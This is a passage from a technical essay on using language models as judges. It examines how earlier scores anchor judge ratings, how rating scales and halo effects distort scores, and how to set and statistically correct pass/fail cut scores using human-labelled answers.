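A swap changes both claims at once, so this result can't show whether the high figure helped one joke or the low figure hurt the other. The claims were also about readers' preferences rather than an earlier score, and these models work differently from chat models, so the effect may not be the same size when a chat model sees an earlier score.

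### When an earlier grade deserves some weight

It isn't obvious that a judge should ignore an earlier score. A real grade from a competent grader is evidence about the answer, and a careful person who had doubts about their own reading would take it into account. Suppose the judge's own reading and the earlier score are both right on average, with independent errors of typical size J and E. The most accurate combination gives the earlier score this weight:

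weight = J² / (J² + E²)

If the judge is typically off by 0.5 and the earlier grader by 1, the weight on the earlier score should be 0.25/1.25, or 0.2. A judge that would score an answer 4.2 on its own, but sees an earlier score of 2.0, should then give it 3.76. The answer now fails a pass mark of 4.0, even though the judge weighted the earlier score correctly. If the earlier score is a random number, its weight should be zero.

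By this formula, the weight of 0.27 that GPT-4.1 gave the earlier score on the relativity summary would be appropriate if the earlier grader's errors were about 1.7 times as large as GPT-4.1's. But the prompt said the answer was a revision, so the earlier score presumably described a different and worse draft and should get less weight for that reason. The judge also couldn't know that the score was random, so Kapetanovic and colleagues claim only that the judgements weren't independent of the earlier score, not that the models knowingly followed random values.

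The compliance test has a similar complication, because it showed GPT-4.1 only wrong labels. Without seeing any label, GPT-4.1 correctly classified 48 of the 222 messages the old classifier had got wrong and 167 of the 219 it had got right. That is 49% overall, about as accurate as the old classifier, which had scored about 50%. With the wrong labels, GPT-4.1 lost 23 correct answers in the first group. It had made 52 mistakes in the second group without labels, and if the old classifier's correct labels had fixed more than 23 of those, showing it all the old labels would have raised its overall accuracy.

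That might not happen, because the two models shared many errors. GPT-4.1 chose the same wrong label on 66% of the old classifier's mistakes, without seeing the classifier's labels. The formula assumes independent errors, but an earlier grade adds less information when the same things mislead both graders, and least when the earlier grader is the same model reading the same text.

Even when a grader uses an earlier grade sensibly, treating the two grades as independent causes errors. Suppose the first grader gives a 2, and the second would have given a 4 but gives a 3.5 after seeing the 2. The average is then 2.75 instead of 3, because the first grade also influenced the second. The graders also appear to agree more than they do.

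*Guiding LLM Peer Reviewers* (Preiss and Yang, 2026) shows that anchoring can improve accuracy. LLM judges scored 98 health research papers from 1 to 4, with or without seeing the score from human experts. Seeing the expert score improved accuracy in all seven settings reported for the full papers. The largest model, Llama 3.1 405B, went from 63.9% to 84.4%. This isn't much evidence of good judgement, since any judge that leans toward the right answer when shown it will get closer to it.

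A more useful test gave the judges each possible score from 1 to 4 for the same paper. Their final score matched the supplied one 31.9% of the time. A judge that ignored the supplied score and always gave the paper the same mark would match it 25% of the time, so the judges rarely copied the score outright. The correlation between supplied and final scores was 0.32, which indicates that the supplied scores still influenced the judges.

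The written reviews changed too. When the judge raised a mark that had been too low after seeing the expert score, its review usually became more positive. When it lowered a mark that had been too high, it wrote less about novelty. A reasoned justification therefore doesn't show that the judge reached its score independently.

### An experiment that could settle it

An experiment to separate sensible updating from undue influence would use answers of known quality and show the judge earlier scores both above and below the right one. Different versions of the prompt would attribute the earlier score to an expert with a stated record of accuracy, a weak grader, or a random number generator. A matched prompt would contain an unrelated number in the same place.

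For each version, the evaluator would estimate how much the judge's score changes for each one-point change in the earlier score, and compare that with the weight in the formula. A judge that updates sensibly should give the expert's score more weight than the weak grader's and give the random number none. When the earlier grades are real, its scores should also move closer to the truth. If its scores still follow a number described to it as random, the judge is making the same error as the people who watched the wheel.

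A test of anchoring should keep the answers fixed, as Kapetanovic and colleagues did. In a revision loop, the model that rewrites the answer also sees the earlier verdict, so a change in score can reflect a change in the text. For systems where several models see each other's output, *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) measures the verdict's effect on the revised answer separately from its effect on the rating.

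Huang and colleagues ran part of this experiment using factual estimates instead of grades. They put an obviously irrelevant statement before some questions, such as "The slot machine stopped on 114" before a question about a pelican's weight. For others, they asked the model whether the answer was higher or lower than a given number, and then asked for an estimate. The table shows the share of questions on which each model met the study's threshold for anchoring.

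| Model | Irrelevant number | Higher-or-lower question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 67.5% | 47.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.0% | 38.3% |
| GPT-4o | 12.8% | 36.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 15.0% | 31.7% |
| Qwen 3 235B, with reasoning | 5.0% | 33.3% |

The slot machine had little effect on the larger models' answers, but the number in the question still shifted them. We would expect this if part of the effect is reasonable, because people who ask whether Norway has more than 2,500 fjords usually have some grounds for choosing that number. The comparison is rough, however, because the two columns use different measures of strength.

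### Marks on reference answers

In the same study that reversed and relabelled rubrics, Li and colleagues tested how the mark on a reference answer affects a judge's scores. They used GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, one to write and the other to check, to produce reference answers deserving each mark from 1 to 4. For a mark of 5, they used the reference answers already in the datasets. When the prompt included a reference answer marked 1 to 4, DeepSeek-V3 and the two Qwen 3 judges tended to give scores close to that mark.

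Adding a reference marked 5 changed 35% to 49% of scores, depending on the judge and dataset, which is more than most of the rubric changes did. But the new scores agreed with human scores better than the scores without a reference did, and about as well as those from any other version tested. Li and colleagues therefore recommend using a full-mark reference.

The improvement probably has more to do with the reference text than with its score of 5. A good reference answer gives the judge much more to check facts against than a poor one does. Because the text changed along with the score, the study can't show how strongly the score itself influences the judge. Changing only the score while keeping the same reference answer would isolate that effect.

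### Several scores in one response

The earliest evidence on scores given in the same response comes from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, asked GPT-4 to rate news summaries for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance in a single response. Its coherence and consistency scores had a correlation of 0.979. The correlation for human experts was only 0.315, partly because they rated most summaries as highly consistent, which left little variation to correlate.

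Stureborg and colleagues also moved coherence to different places in the list. When coherence came first, GPT-3.5 Turbo's agreement with experts on it was 0.400, compared with 0.391 when it came second, 0.359 third and 0.368 last. This modest drop could come from the length of the response as well as from the earlier scores. They advise asking for one attribute at a time.

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) supports the advice. It measures halo, the tendency of separate scores to move together more than the quality of the work explains. Scoring each criterion of a student essay in its own call cut the median halo of six cheaper judges from 0.31 to 0.16. Human graders show halo too, and when judges and trained raters were compared on the same two sets of essays, no judge showed more than the worse of the two human raters.

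A grader's verdict on a yes/no criterion also depends on which other criteria it grades in the same call. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compared grading all criteria in one call with grading each in a separate call, using medical conversations that each had up to ten criteria. Qwen 3 32B gave the same verdict both ways on 88.7% of criteria, but on every criterion for only 36% of conversations. That is close to the 34% expected for conversations with nine independent criteria and 88.7% agreement on each. Noise explains little of the disagreement, because repeated runs agreed at least 98% of the time.

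In the same paper, judges were trained to give the verdicts they would have given in separate calls. On science questions, this raised the share of complete matches from 22% to 59% for Qwen 3 8B. It didn't help Qwen 3 32B on the medical conversations.

### Verdicts on earlier answers

Earlier verdicts can also produce a contrast effect, the opposite of anchoring, in which one verdict makes the opposite verdict more likely on the next item. In *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, Li and Ding (2026) had three judges accept or reject each of 30 research proposals in turn within a single prompt, and repeated this 200 times with the proposals in different orders. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 73.0% of proposals that came right after a rejection and 66.6% of those right after an acceptance.

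Some of that gap is automatic, because once a judge accepts a strong proposal, the remaining ones are slightly weaker on average. With 30 proposals, this can account for at most 1/29, or 3.4 of the 6.4 percentage points. Li and Ding also fitted a model that adjusts for the quality of each proposal, and accepting one proposal still made all three judges less likely to accept the next. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the effect lasted over the next three proposals.

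The judges may have been comparing each proposal with the one before, or trying to keep their acceptances at a reasonable level. Either way, an earlier grade for the same answer can have the opposite effect from an earlier grade for a different answer, so an evaluator can't correct for both by shifting scores in one direction.

### Where the effect arises inside a model

Huang and colleagues used causal tracing to look for the source of anchoring inside Llama 3.1 8B. They ran the model normally, ran it again with its input corrupted, and then repeated the corrupted run while restoring the original internal state at one word and one layer. If this brings back the original answer, the restored state matters for that answer.

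Restoring the state at the anchor and at the words "higher" and "lower" mattered only before the middle of the model's 32 layers. The researchers conclude that anchoring is shallow, meaning it happens while the model is still combining nearby words and not in its later, more abstract processing.

This is weak evidence about judges because it comes from ten estimation questions and one small model, which was the only judge without a clear shift in the revision test by Kapetanovic and colleagues. The anchor words also mattered no more than the ordinary subject words of the question. Every word enters the model through the early layers, so an early effect doesn't show that the model handles anchors differently from other information.

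### Warnings, reasoning and leaving the score out

Kapetanovic and colleagues tried two additions to the prompt. One required GPT-4.1 to analyse the answer criterion by criterion before scoring, and the other told it to disregard prior scores, attempt numbers and revision metadata. These are the results for the relativity summary:

| Prompt | Score without metadata | Score with metadata | Shift | Change per point of earlier score |
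| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 4.245 | 3.817 | −0.429 | 0.267 |
| Step-by-step analysis | 4.458 | 3.825 | −0.633 | 0.506 |
| Warning | 4.500 | 4.043 | −0.457 | −0.007 |

Step-by-step analysis made the judge more sensitive to the earlier score. With the warning, the new score no longer depended on how high the earlier score was, but including an earlier score still lowered the new one by almost half a point. The warning also raised the score of an answer with no metadata, so an evaluator who adds one may have to reset the pass mark.

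The same additions did better in the compliance test, where GPT-4.1 saw only wrong labels:

| Prompt | Old errors corrected, no label | Old errors corrected, wrong label | Other messages correct, no label | Other messages correct, wrong label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 21.6% | 11.3% | 76.3% | 68.5% |
| Step-by-step analysis | 36.9% | 22.5% | 68.0% | 62.6% |
| Warning | 29.7% | 22.5% | 74.4% | 74.4% |

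The warning removed the average loss on messages the old classifier had labeled correctly, but not on those it had mislabeled. Step-by-step analysis helped GPT-4.1 on the mislabeled messages and hurt it on the others, whether or not it saw a label.

Huang and colleagues had similarly mixed results with estimation questions. Asking Llama 3.1 8B to set its own standard before answering reduced the share of anchored questions from 34.7% to 24.7%, but this had no effect on Qwen 2.5 7B. Giving Llama background knowledge raised the share to 50.5%. The two reasoning models had the lowest shares, at 22% and 25%, though GPT-4o's was only slightly higher at 27%. One of the reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1, still lowered its scores by 0.27 in the revision test.

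Leaving the earlier score out of the prompt works better than any of these, because the judge then has no number to anchor on. It also saves tokens, while the warning added 6% to the cost of a call and step-by-step analysis added 18%. In the compliance test, no prompt did better with the wrong label than without it.

An evaluator who thinks the earlier grade is informative can still use it by having the judge score the answer without seeing that grade and then combining the two scores, with a weight estimated from answers that people have also graded. This keeps a record of both scores and lets the evaluator choose deliberately how much the earlier grade counts. If the judge has to check whether a revision fixed earlier complaints, the evaluator can show it the complaints without the score, although written criticism may also anchor the next score.

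## From ratings to pass decisions

A release decision is a yes or a no, so the evaluator has to convert ratings into one by choosing how to read a score from the judge's output, how to combine scores from several criteria or runs, and where to put the cut score. Any of these choices can change which answers pass, even if the judge's assessment of the answers stays the same.

### Reading a score

Suppose a judge grading from 1 to 5 puts 5% of its probability on a 2, 20% on a 3, 60% on a 4 and 15% on a 5. With a cutoff of 4.0, the answer passes if its rating is the most likely score, which is 4, but fails if its rating is the probability-weighted mean, which is 3.85.

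At a cut of 4.0, the mean is always stricter than the most likely score. Only a 5 can offset the scores below 4, so the mean reaches 4.0 only if a 5 is at least as likely as any of those lower scores. Apart from exact ties, every answer that passes on its mean also passes on its most likely score, and many pass only on their most likely score. An evaluator who switches to the mean without lowering the cut will see the pass rate fall. Lowering the cut to about 3.5 would roughly undo this.

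The mean is still the better score to build on because it breaks ties, as *TrustJudge* (2025) shows formally. A cautious evaluator can also penalise uncertainty. Wang and colleagues lowered each mean by an amount that grows with the spread of probability below it. On RewardBench, this raised accuracy from 88.0% to 88.4% for GPT-4o and from 79.3% to 79.9% for Llama 3.1 8B. The gains are tiny, but the test was to pick the better of two answers, and a small chance of a very bad answer matters more when deciding whether an answer should pass.

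If the provider doesn't expose probabilities, the evaluator can average scores from repeated runs instead. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini score pairs of answers to 29 tasks on a 1–10 scale, with 50 runs per answer. A judge's scores for the same answer had a standard deviation of about 0.6, and this run-to-run noise made up 44.7% of the variance in scores. The share would be lower for answers of more varied quality, since nearly all of these averaged above 9.

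Noise of that size matters for answers that score near the cutoff. With a cutoff of 9.0 and roughly bell-shaped noise, an answer whose long-run average is 9.3 passes on 69% of single runs, and one with an average of 8.7 passes on 31%. Averaging nine runs changes these rates to 93% and 7%.

### Averages and minimums

An answer that gets a 5 for relevance, a 5 for fluency and a 2 for accuracy passes with an average of 4.0, but it would fail under a rule that requires at least a 3 on every criterion. Averaging lets good style make up for a factual error, so it is a poor rule for something like medical advice.

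Minimum scores are more sensitive than averages to the judge's errors. Suppose an answer deserves exactly 4.0 on each of four criteria, and the judge's errors are independent, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5. The expected average of the four scores is 4.0, but the expected lowest score is only about 3.5. Adding criteria makes this worse. If errors are independent, an acceptable answer with a 95% chance of clearing each of ten criteria has only a 60% chance of clearing them all. Halo reduces the effect because correlated errors are less likely to produce a single low score.

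Averaging also dilutes a bias that affects one criterion. A shift of 0.5 points on one of four criteria moves the average by only 0.125, but it can decide whether an output passes a rule that requires a minimum score on every criterion. Reordering the criteria can cause a shift that large. A reasonable compromise is to average most criteria and set minimums only for those where a failure is unacceptable.

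### A small bias near the cut

How much damage a bias does to a pass rate depends on how many answers score near the cut. Suppose scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.4, the cut is 4.0, and an earlier failing score in the prompt lowers every new score by 0.4:

| Mean score without the bias | Pass rate without the bias | Pass rate with the bias | Failures multiply by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
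| 4.2 | 69% | 31% | 2.2 |
| 4.8 | 98% | 84% | 7 |

The bias causes only those answers that would have scored between 4.0 and 4.4 to fail, which is 38% of answers in the first row and 14% in the second. The second row is only a rough guide because a bell curve centered on 4.8 extends past the top of a 5-point scale. The pass rate falls less in the second row, but failures rise from about 2% to 16%, which someone handling rejected answers would notice.

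Kapetanovic and colleagues measured falls in acceptance of up to 22 percentage points, so the example is plausible. Lowering the cutoff to 3.6 would cancel a shift of 0.4 only if the shift were the same for every answer, and the shift they measured varied from answer to answer.

### Scores that bunch together

Real ratings rarely look like a bell curve. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) had LLM judges grade essays from the Thai bar exam on a scale with half points. Claude Haiku 4.5's 150 baseline grades averaged 5.03, but the 15 scores the study used to compare graders were all either 3.5 or 7.5. The model's written justifications were coherent legal analyses, so the problem was in how it used the scale. Any pass mark from 4 to 7.5 would have produced the same 15 pass/fail decisions.

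Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, found similar bunching when five open models scored political texts from 1 to 9. Llama 3.3 70B gave most campaign advertisements either a 1 or an 8. The scores also bunched in different places for different models. Agreement between pairs of models ranged from 0.08 to 0.90, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

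Scores probably cluster on certain numbers partly because those numbers are much more common in training text. In one large training set, "25 percent" appears about five times as often as "24 percent" or "26 percent". Using the probability-weighted mean spread the scores out and made them more accurate, but it helps less when a model is very confident. Llama 3.3 70B put so much probability on one score that averaging changed little.

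When scores bunch together, a small change in the cut can change the pass rate sharply. If 60% of a judge's scores are exactly 4, moving the cut from 4.0 to 4.1 fails all of those answers. Bunching also creates ties among the top answers. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found that judges rating one answer at a time gave mostly high scores, with small differences between good and bad answers. At least one rating in five also differed from the judge's most common score for that answer. When scores are this close together, a small inconsistency can change how the answers rank.

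### Why "4 out of 5" has no fixed meaning

A passing score of 4 can be stricter with one judge than with another. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), human raters gave a 4 or 5 in 25.4% of their ratings of writing traits such as grammar and cohesion. One judge, Decider Score, did so in 10.8%, and several others never exceeded 9.3% on any trait. A passing score of 4 would pass more than twice as many texts with the human raters as with these judges.

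The 25.4% figure is a fairer comparison than the study's official labels, which put 36.3% of texts at 4 or 5 and make the judges look even stricter. Those labels average two human ratings and round halves up, so much of the extra gap comes from rounding.

GPT-5 mini was close to the opposite extreme in Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), *Same Judgment, Different Scores*. It gave its own answers to the Arena-Hard prompts an average of 4.87 on a scale from 0 to 5. If it used only whole numbers, at least 93% of those answers would pass a cut of 4, because each failing answer would score at least two points below the maximum. A cut of 4 would therefore filter out very few answers, though this doesn't show that the judge was too lenient, since the answers may well have been good.

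Jo and colleagues found that the scale itself also changes the scores. Kim and colleagues kept the answers, criteria and judge fixed and varied only the range, testing 13 ranges that included 0–5, 0–100 and unusual ones such as 0.74–1.48. After conversion to a common 100-point scale, 14.2% of scores differed from the 0–5 scores by more than 10 points, and 5.7% by more than 20. The effect was larger for tasks that call for judgement, such as grading writing, than for mathematics or code.

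Much of the 14.2% could be noise, since the comparison has no repeat run on the 0–5 scale. The repeated prompts in the reversed-scale test showed that GPT-5 mini is noisy enough to make this possible. Two of the experiments also used the same range, 0.74–1.48, yet 28.8% of Arena-Hard scores moved by more than 10 points in one and 13.8% in the other.

Some ranges had an effect too large to be noise. With a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, an average of 81.5% of scores per benchmark moved by more than 10 points. This is probably because judges tend to give round numbers, and a 7 for an excellent answer on that scale converts to only 80 out of 100.

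### Which scale agrees best with people

In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had twelve graduate students and six models score the same 150 items from 0 to 5, from 0 to 10 and from 0 to 100. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which drops when two graders use different parts of the scale, even if they rank the items identically. That makes it more relevant to a cut score than an ordinary correlation is.

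The average model score agreed best with the average human score on the 0–5 scale and worst on the 0–10 scale, but the best scale varied between benchmarks, and each benchmark had only 25 items. Pooling very different tasks also makes agreement look better, because large differences in quality are easy to agree on. On chatbot answers and news summaries, where quality is more subjective, the models often scored inconsistently when the scale changed.

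Graders could use fractions on every scale, so the results concern the range of numbers, not how many scores were available. A 0–5 scale is a sensible default on this evidence, but it would be a mistake to switch to it after setting a passing cutoff on another scale.

### Setting the cut from human verdicts

Since the number has no fixed meaning, the cut has to come from answers that people have already judged. Educational testing has two standard ways to do this. In the contrasting-groups method, people label a sample of answers as passes or fails without seeing the judge's scores, and the evaluator looks for the cut that best separates the two groups. Here is an invented example with 100 human passes and 100 human fails:

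| Cut | Human passes that clear it | Human fails that clear it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3.5 | 97 | 45 |
| 4.0 | 90 | 20 |
| 4.5 | 65 | 6 |

Sensitivity is the share of human-passed outputs that the judge also passes, and specificity is the share of human-failed outputs that it also fails. At a cutoff of 4.0, sensitivity is 0.90 and specificity is 0.80. Raising the cutoff lowers sensitivity and raises specificity.

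If both kinds of error are equally serious, 4.0 is the best of these cuts, with 30 errors, compared with 48 at 3.5 and 41 at 4.5. If passing a bad answer is five times as serious as failing a good one, 4.5 is the best. The best cut also depends on the mix of answers. If 90% of the answers reaching the gate are good and both kinds of error are equally serious, there are about 7 errors per 100 answers at 3.5, 11 at 4.0 and 32 at 4.5. An evaluator who labels equal numbers of passes and fails therefore has to reweight them to match real use.

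In the borderline method, people pick out answers that are only just acceptable, and the median judge score of those answers becomes the cut. This concentrates human effort on the answers that matter most and doesn't need a large collection of clear failures. But truly borderline answers can be scarce, and people may call an answer borderline because they're unsure about it. The method also works badly with a judge that bunches its scores. If half the borderline answers get a 3.5 and the other half a 7.5, any number in between is a median.

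With either method, the cut belongs to a particular combination of judge, prompt, scale and way of reading the score. Because the evaluator chose it to fit one sample, its error rates on that sample will look slightly too good, and a fresh set of labeled answers gives a fairer estimate. (Comparisons with an answer of known status can also supply a cut, and examination boards have long carried cuts from one paper to the next.)

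### Agreement beyond chance

At a cut of 4.0, the judge in the example agrees with people on 170 of 200 answers, or 85%. Some of that agreement would occur by luck. The judge passes 55% of answers and people pass 50%, so if the verdicts were unrelated, they would still match on 0.55 × 0.50 + 0.45 × 0.50, or 50%. Cohen's kappa removes this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

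That gives a kappa of (0.85 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50), or 0.70. Kappa also depends on the share of answers that are good, so it can change even when the judge gets no better or worse. If 90% of answers are good and the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, agreement rises to 89%, but chance agreement rises to 76% and kappa falls to 0.53.

Norman and colleagues reported raw agreement and kappa for 21 judges on MT-Bench, JudgeBench and RewardBench. These are their figures for eight of them:

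| Judge | MT-Bench, raw | MT-Bench, kappa | JudgeBench, raw | JudgeBench, kappa | RewardBench, raw | RewardBench, kappa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 0.511 | 96.4% | 0.841 | 95.6% | 0.898 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 0.489 | 95.6% | 0.875 | 94.3% | 0.879 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 84.5% | 0.486 | 79.1% | 0.545 | 92.1% | 0.826 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 0.465 | 66.4% | 0.283 | 89.2% | 0.769 |
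| GPT-5.4 | 83.6% | 0.457 | 81.2% | 0.606 | 94.0% | 0.879 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.2% | 0.435 | 83.1% | 0.653 | 93.7% | 0.873 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 81.0% | 0.406 | 64.5% | 0.289 | 82.9% | 0.616 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 78.8% | 0.376 | 69.6% | 0.372 | 90.1% | 0.798 |

On MT-Bench, kappa averaged 38.6 points below raw agreement. Norman and colleagues call this "kappa deflation" and attribute it to the correction for chance, given labels spread evenly over A, B and tie. The arithmetic doesn't support that explanation, because with three equally common labels, chance agreement is one third, the lowest it can be. Raw agreement of 85% would then give a kappa of 0.775, not 0.48.

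The two columns almost certainly cover different pairs. The raw figure leaves out pairs that people called ties, while kappa appears to include them, although the paper doesn't state this explicitly. With chance agreement of one third, a kappa of 0.48 requires agreement on 65% of pairs. This is very close to the 66% agreement that Zheng and colleagues found between GPT-4 and human experts on MT-Bench when they counted ties. Every pair in RewardBench has a winner, and kappa there is close to what chance correction alone predicts (for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.91 predicted and 0.898 reported).

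So most of the drop on MT-Bench comes from disagreement about ties, and people disagree about ties too. The human experts in Zheng and colleagues' study agreed with each other on 63% of pairs when ties were included, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.45 under the same assumption. The 21 judges' kappas range from 0.376 to 0.511, so the stronger judges agree with people about as well as people agree with each other.

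The differences between benchmarks are more informative. MT-Bench barely separates the judges, while kappa on JudgeBench ranges from 0.271 to 0.875. Llama 3.3 70B ranks fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench, and MiniMax M2.7 goes from seventeenth to fifth. But all these figures are for pairwise comparisons, so they don't give a judge's sensitivity or specificity at a cut score. An evaluator running a gate has to measure those separately.

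### Correcting the pass rate

Known error rates let an evaluator correct the overall pass rate without relabeling every answer. Let t be the share of answers that people would pass. The judge passes most of these and some of the others:

observed = sensitivity × t + (1 − specificity) × (1 − t)

Collecting the terms in t gives observed = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × t + (1 − specificity). Solving for t gives the corrected pass rate:

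t = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With a sensitivity of 0.90, a specificity of 0.80 and an observed pass rate of 55%, the true pass rate t is 0.35/0.70, or 50%. The same judge would pass too few answers if the true rate were above 67%. At a true rate of 90%, for example, it would pass 83% of answers. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) credits the formula to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 for medical screening tests.

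The formula corrects the rate but not the individual verdicts. In the example, the judge passes 55 of every 100 answers, of which 45 are good. The evaluator knows that about 10 of the passed answers are bad, but not which ones.

The denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to quality. When J is small, dividing by it magnifies any error in the inputs. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge of transaction agents in production that caught roughly one known defect pattern in five. If the judge had the same hit rate on individual defects and no false alarms, flagging 2% of cases would mean 10% were defective. Neither condition was established, so the paper presents its correction as an illustration. A flagged rate near zero from such a judge is very weak evidence about the true defect rate.

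### How many labels the correction needs

The evaluator has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from a limited number of human labels, and that uncertainty carries over into the corrected rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give its approximate variance. With n judged answers, m₁ labeled passes and m₀ labeled fails, it is:

[observed(1 − observed)/n + t² × sensitivity(1 − sensitivity)/m₁ + (1 − t)² × specificity(1 − specificity)/m₀] / J²

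Suppose the judge in the example grades 1,000 answers and people have labeled 100 passes and 100 fails. The corrected rate is 50%, with a 95% interval from about 42% to 58%. An interval around the raw 55% that ignores the judge's errors would run from 52% to 58%, which is much narrower and excludes the true rate.

Lee and colleagues suggest that about 200 labels can narrow the interval to less than 10 percentage points. That figure comes from a favourable case, in which the observed pass rate equals the judge's false-pass rate. The estimated true rate is then zero, so cutting the interval off at zero removes half of it. The judge in the example would need about 400 labels for an interval that narrow, even with unlimited judged answers.

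Using human labels alone may be better than using a judge. If people label 200 randomly chosen answers and half pass, the 95% margin of error is 6.9 points. Using 200 labels to correct the judge's verdicts on an unlimited number of answers gives a margin of 7.0 points. Lee and colleagues work out when the correction is more precise than human labels alone. With a true pass rate of 50% and many labels, a judge whose sensitivity and specificity are equal needs both to exceed about 85%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition for that benchmark, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1 mini met the condition for AlpacaEval, an easier task.

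An alternative, prediction-powered inference, starts with the human pass rate in the labeled sample, then adds a fraction of the difference between the judge's pass rate on the new answers and its pass rate on the labeled ones. The fraction can be set to reduce the variance. If the judge is useless, the fraction goes to zero, leaving the human pass rate as the estimate. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, reports that *Efficient Inference* found this method more precise than the Rogan–Gladen formula for yes/no verdicts.

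Small labeled samples are a particular problem for comparisons, because both corrected rates are uncertain. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) had 48 labeled rows for each of two conditions. Correction reduced the difference between the conditions from 11.3 to 3.2 percentage points, while it was 7.0 points according to the study's main rater, itself a language model. The corrected figure was hardly closer to 7.0 than the raw one, and the paper concludes that 48 rows per condition are too few for a precise result.

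### When the error rates change

Labeled answers often come from an earlier batch than the ones being assessed. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan–Gladen formula still works if the share of good answers has changed, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity haven't. If the true pass rate rises from 50% to 80%, the judge in the example passes 76% of answers and the formula returns 80%. The basic form of prediction-powered inference instead adds the full change in the judge's pass rate to the old human rate, which gives 50 + (76 − 55), or 71%.

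But the correction is also wrong if the error rates change. Suppose the true pass rate stays at 50% and new tasks lower the judge's specificity from 0.80 to 0.60. The judge now passes 65% of answers, and the formula with the old rates gives an estimate of 64%.

The error rates can change even if the judge doesn't, because a judge is most likely to be wrong about answers close to the cut. Its sensitivity and specificity therefore depend on how many answers are close. Suppose true quality follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.4, people pass everything from 4.0 up, and the judge's scores have a typical error of 0.3. When mean quality is 4.2, the judge's sensitivity is 0.84 and its specificity is 0.76. When mean quality rises to 4.8, sensitivity rises to 0.96 because few good answers are near the cut. Specificity falls to 0.67 because most of the remaining bad answers are near it.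 Correcting the second batch's pass rate with error rates from the first gives 118%.

An evaluator who gets an impossible result at least knows something is wrong, but smaller changes in quality would produce a wrong number that looks believable. The assumption that only the share of good answers changes suits questions with a clear right answer better than it suits a cutoff on a continuous scale.

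Fiedler studied what happens when evaluators use one set of error rates for two different models. On biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, Gemma 3 12B was really 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. These are the estimates of that difference with Mistral Large as the judge:

| Method | Estimated difference (points) | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
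| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Prediction-powered, separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Applying the same error-rate correction to both models made an already wrong estimate of their difference much worse. When two models share error rates, the specificity terms cancel and the corrected difference is the raw difference divided by J. The judge's J was 0.382 on Qwen's answers and only 0.094 on Gemma's. Dividing the raw difference of −12.7 points by 0.382 gives about −33, so the published estimate matches one that applies Qwen's error rates to both models. With Gemma 4 31B as the judge, the shared correction gave −21.8 points.

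Using separate error rates removed the false confidence but left an interval too wide to use. The prediction-powered estimate had the right sign but was three times too large, and its interval excluded the true difference. None of these methods can produce a precise comparison from a judge this weak.

Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between them, with intervals, before trusting a shared correction. The shared correction can still mislead when this check finds no clear difference in J. That happened on mathematics questions, where the two models' accuracy differed by only 0.3 points. With Mistral Large as the judge, the shared correction put Gemma 3 behind by 8.9 points, and the interval for that gap excluded zero.

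Many evaluators will still have to reuse error rates, because labeling every new group of answers is expensive. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a classifier with a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968 to decide whether pairs drawn from different reviewers were similar, then corrected its results over 65,704 pairs. The labeled sample contained no pairs in which both reviewers were human. The paper describes the assumption that the error rates carry over to those pairs as plausible but untested. Because the classifier's J is 0.84, modest changes in the error rates would distort the corrected results far less than in Fiedler's biology test, but labeling a small sample of human pairs would have tested the assumption directly.

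## From comparisons to pass decisions

Suppose two models answer a set of questions about drug doses. Every answer gives a dangerous dose, but one model's explanations are clearer. A judge asked to pick the better answer might prefer that model 60% of the time. That result is reasonable as a comparison, but none of the answers should pass.

In the Bradley–Terry formula, a 60% win rate means a quality gap of about 0.4, whether both models are excellent or both are dangerous. A rating scale has a score that means "unacceptable", even if a judge uses the scale badly. Comparisons have no such reference point, so the evaluator has to supply one.

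### Better agents that still fail

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collected 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, game development and data analysis, together with the work a professional had delivered for each. Human graders compared the AI agents with each other, which gave each agent a relative score. They also decided whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good as the professional's. The relative scores showed steady improvement from agent to agent, but the best agent produced acceptable work on only 2.5% of projects.

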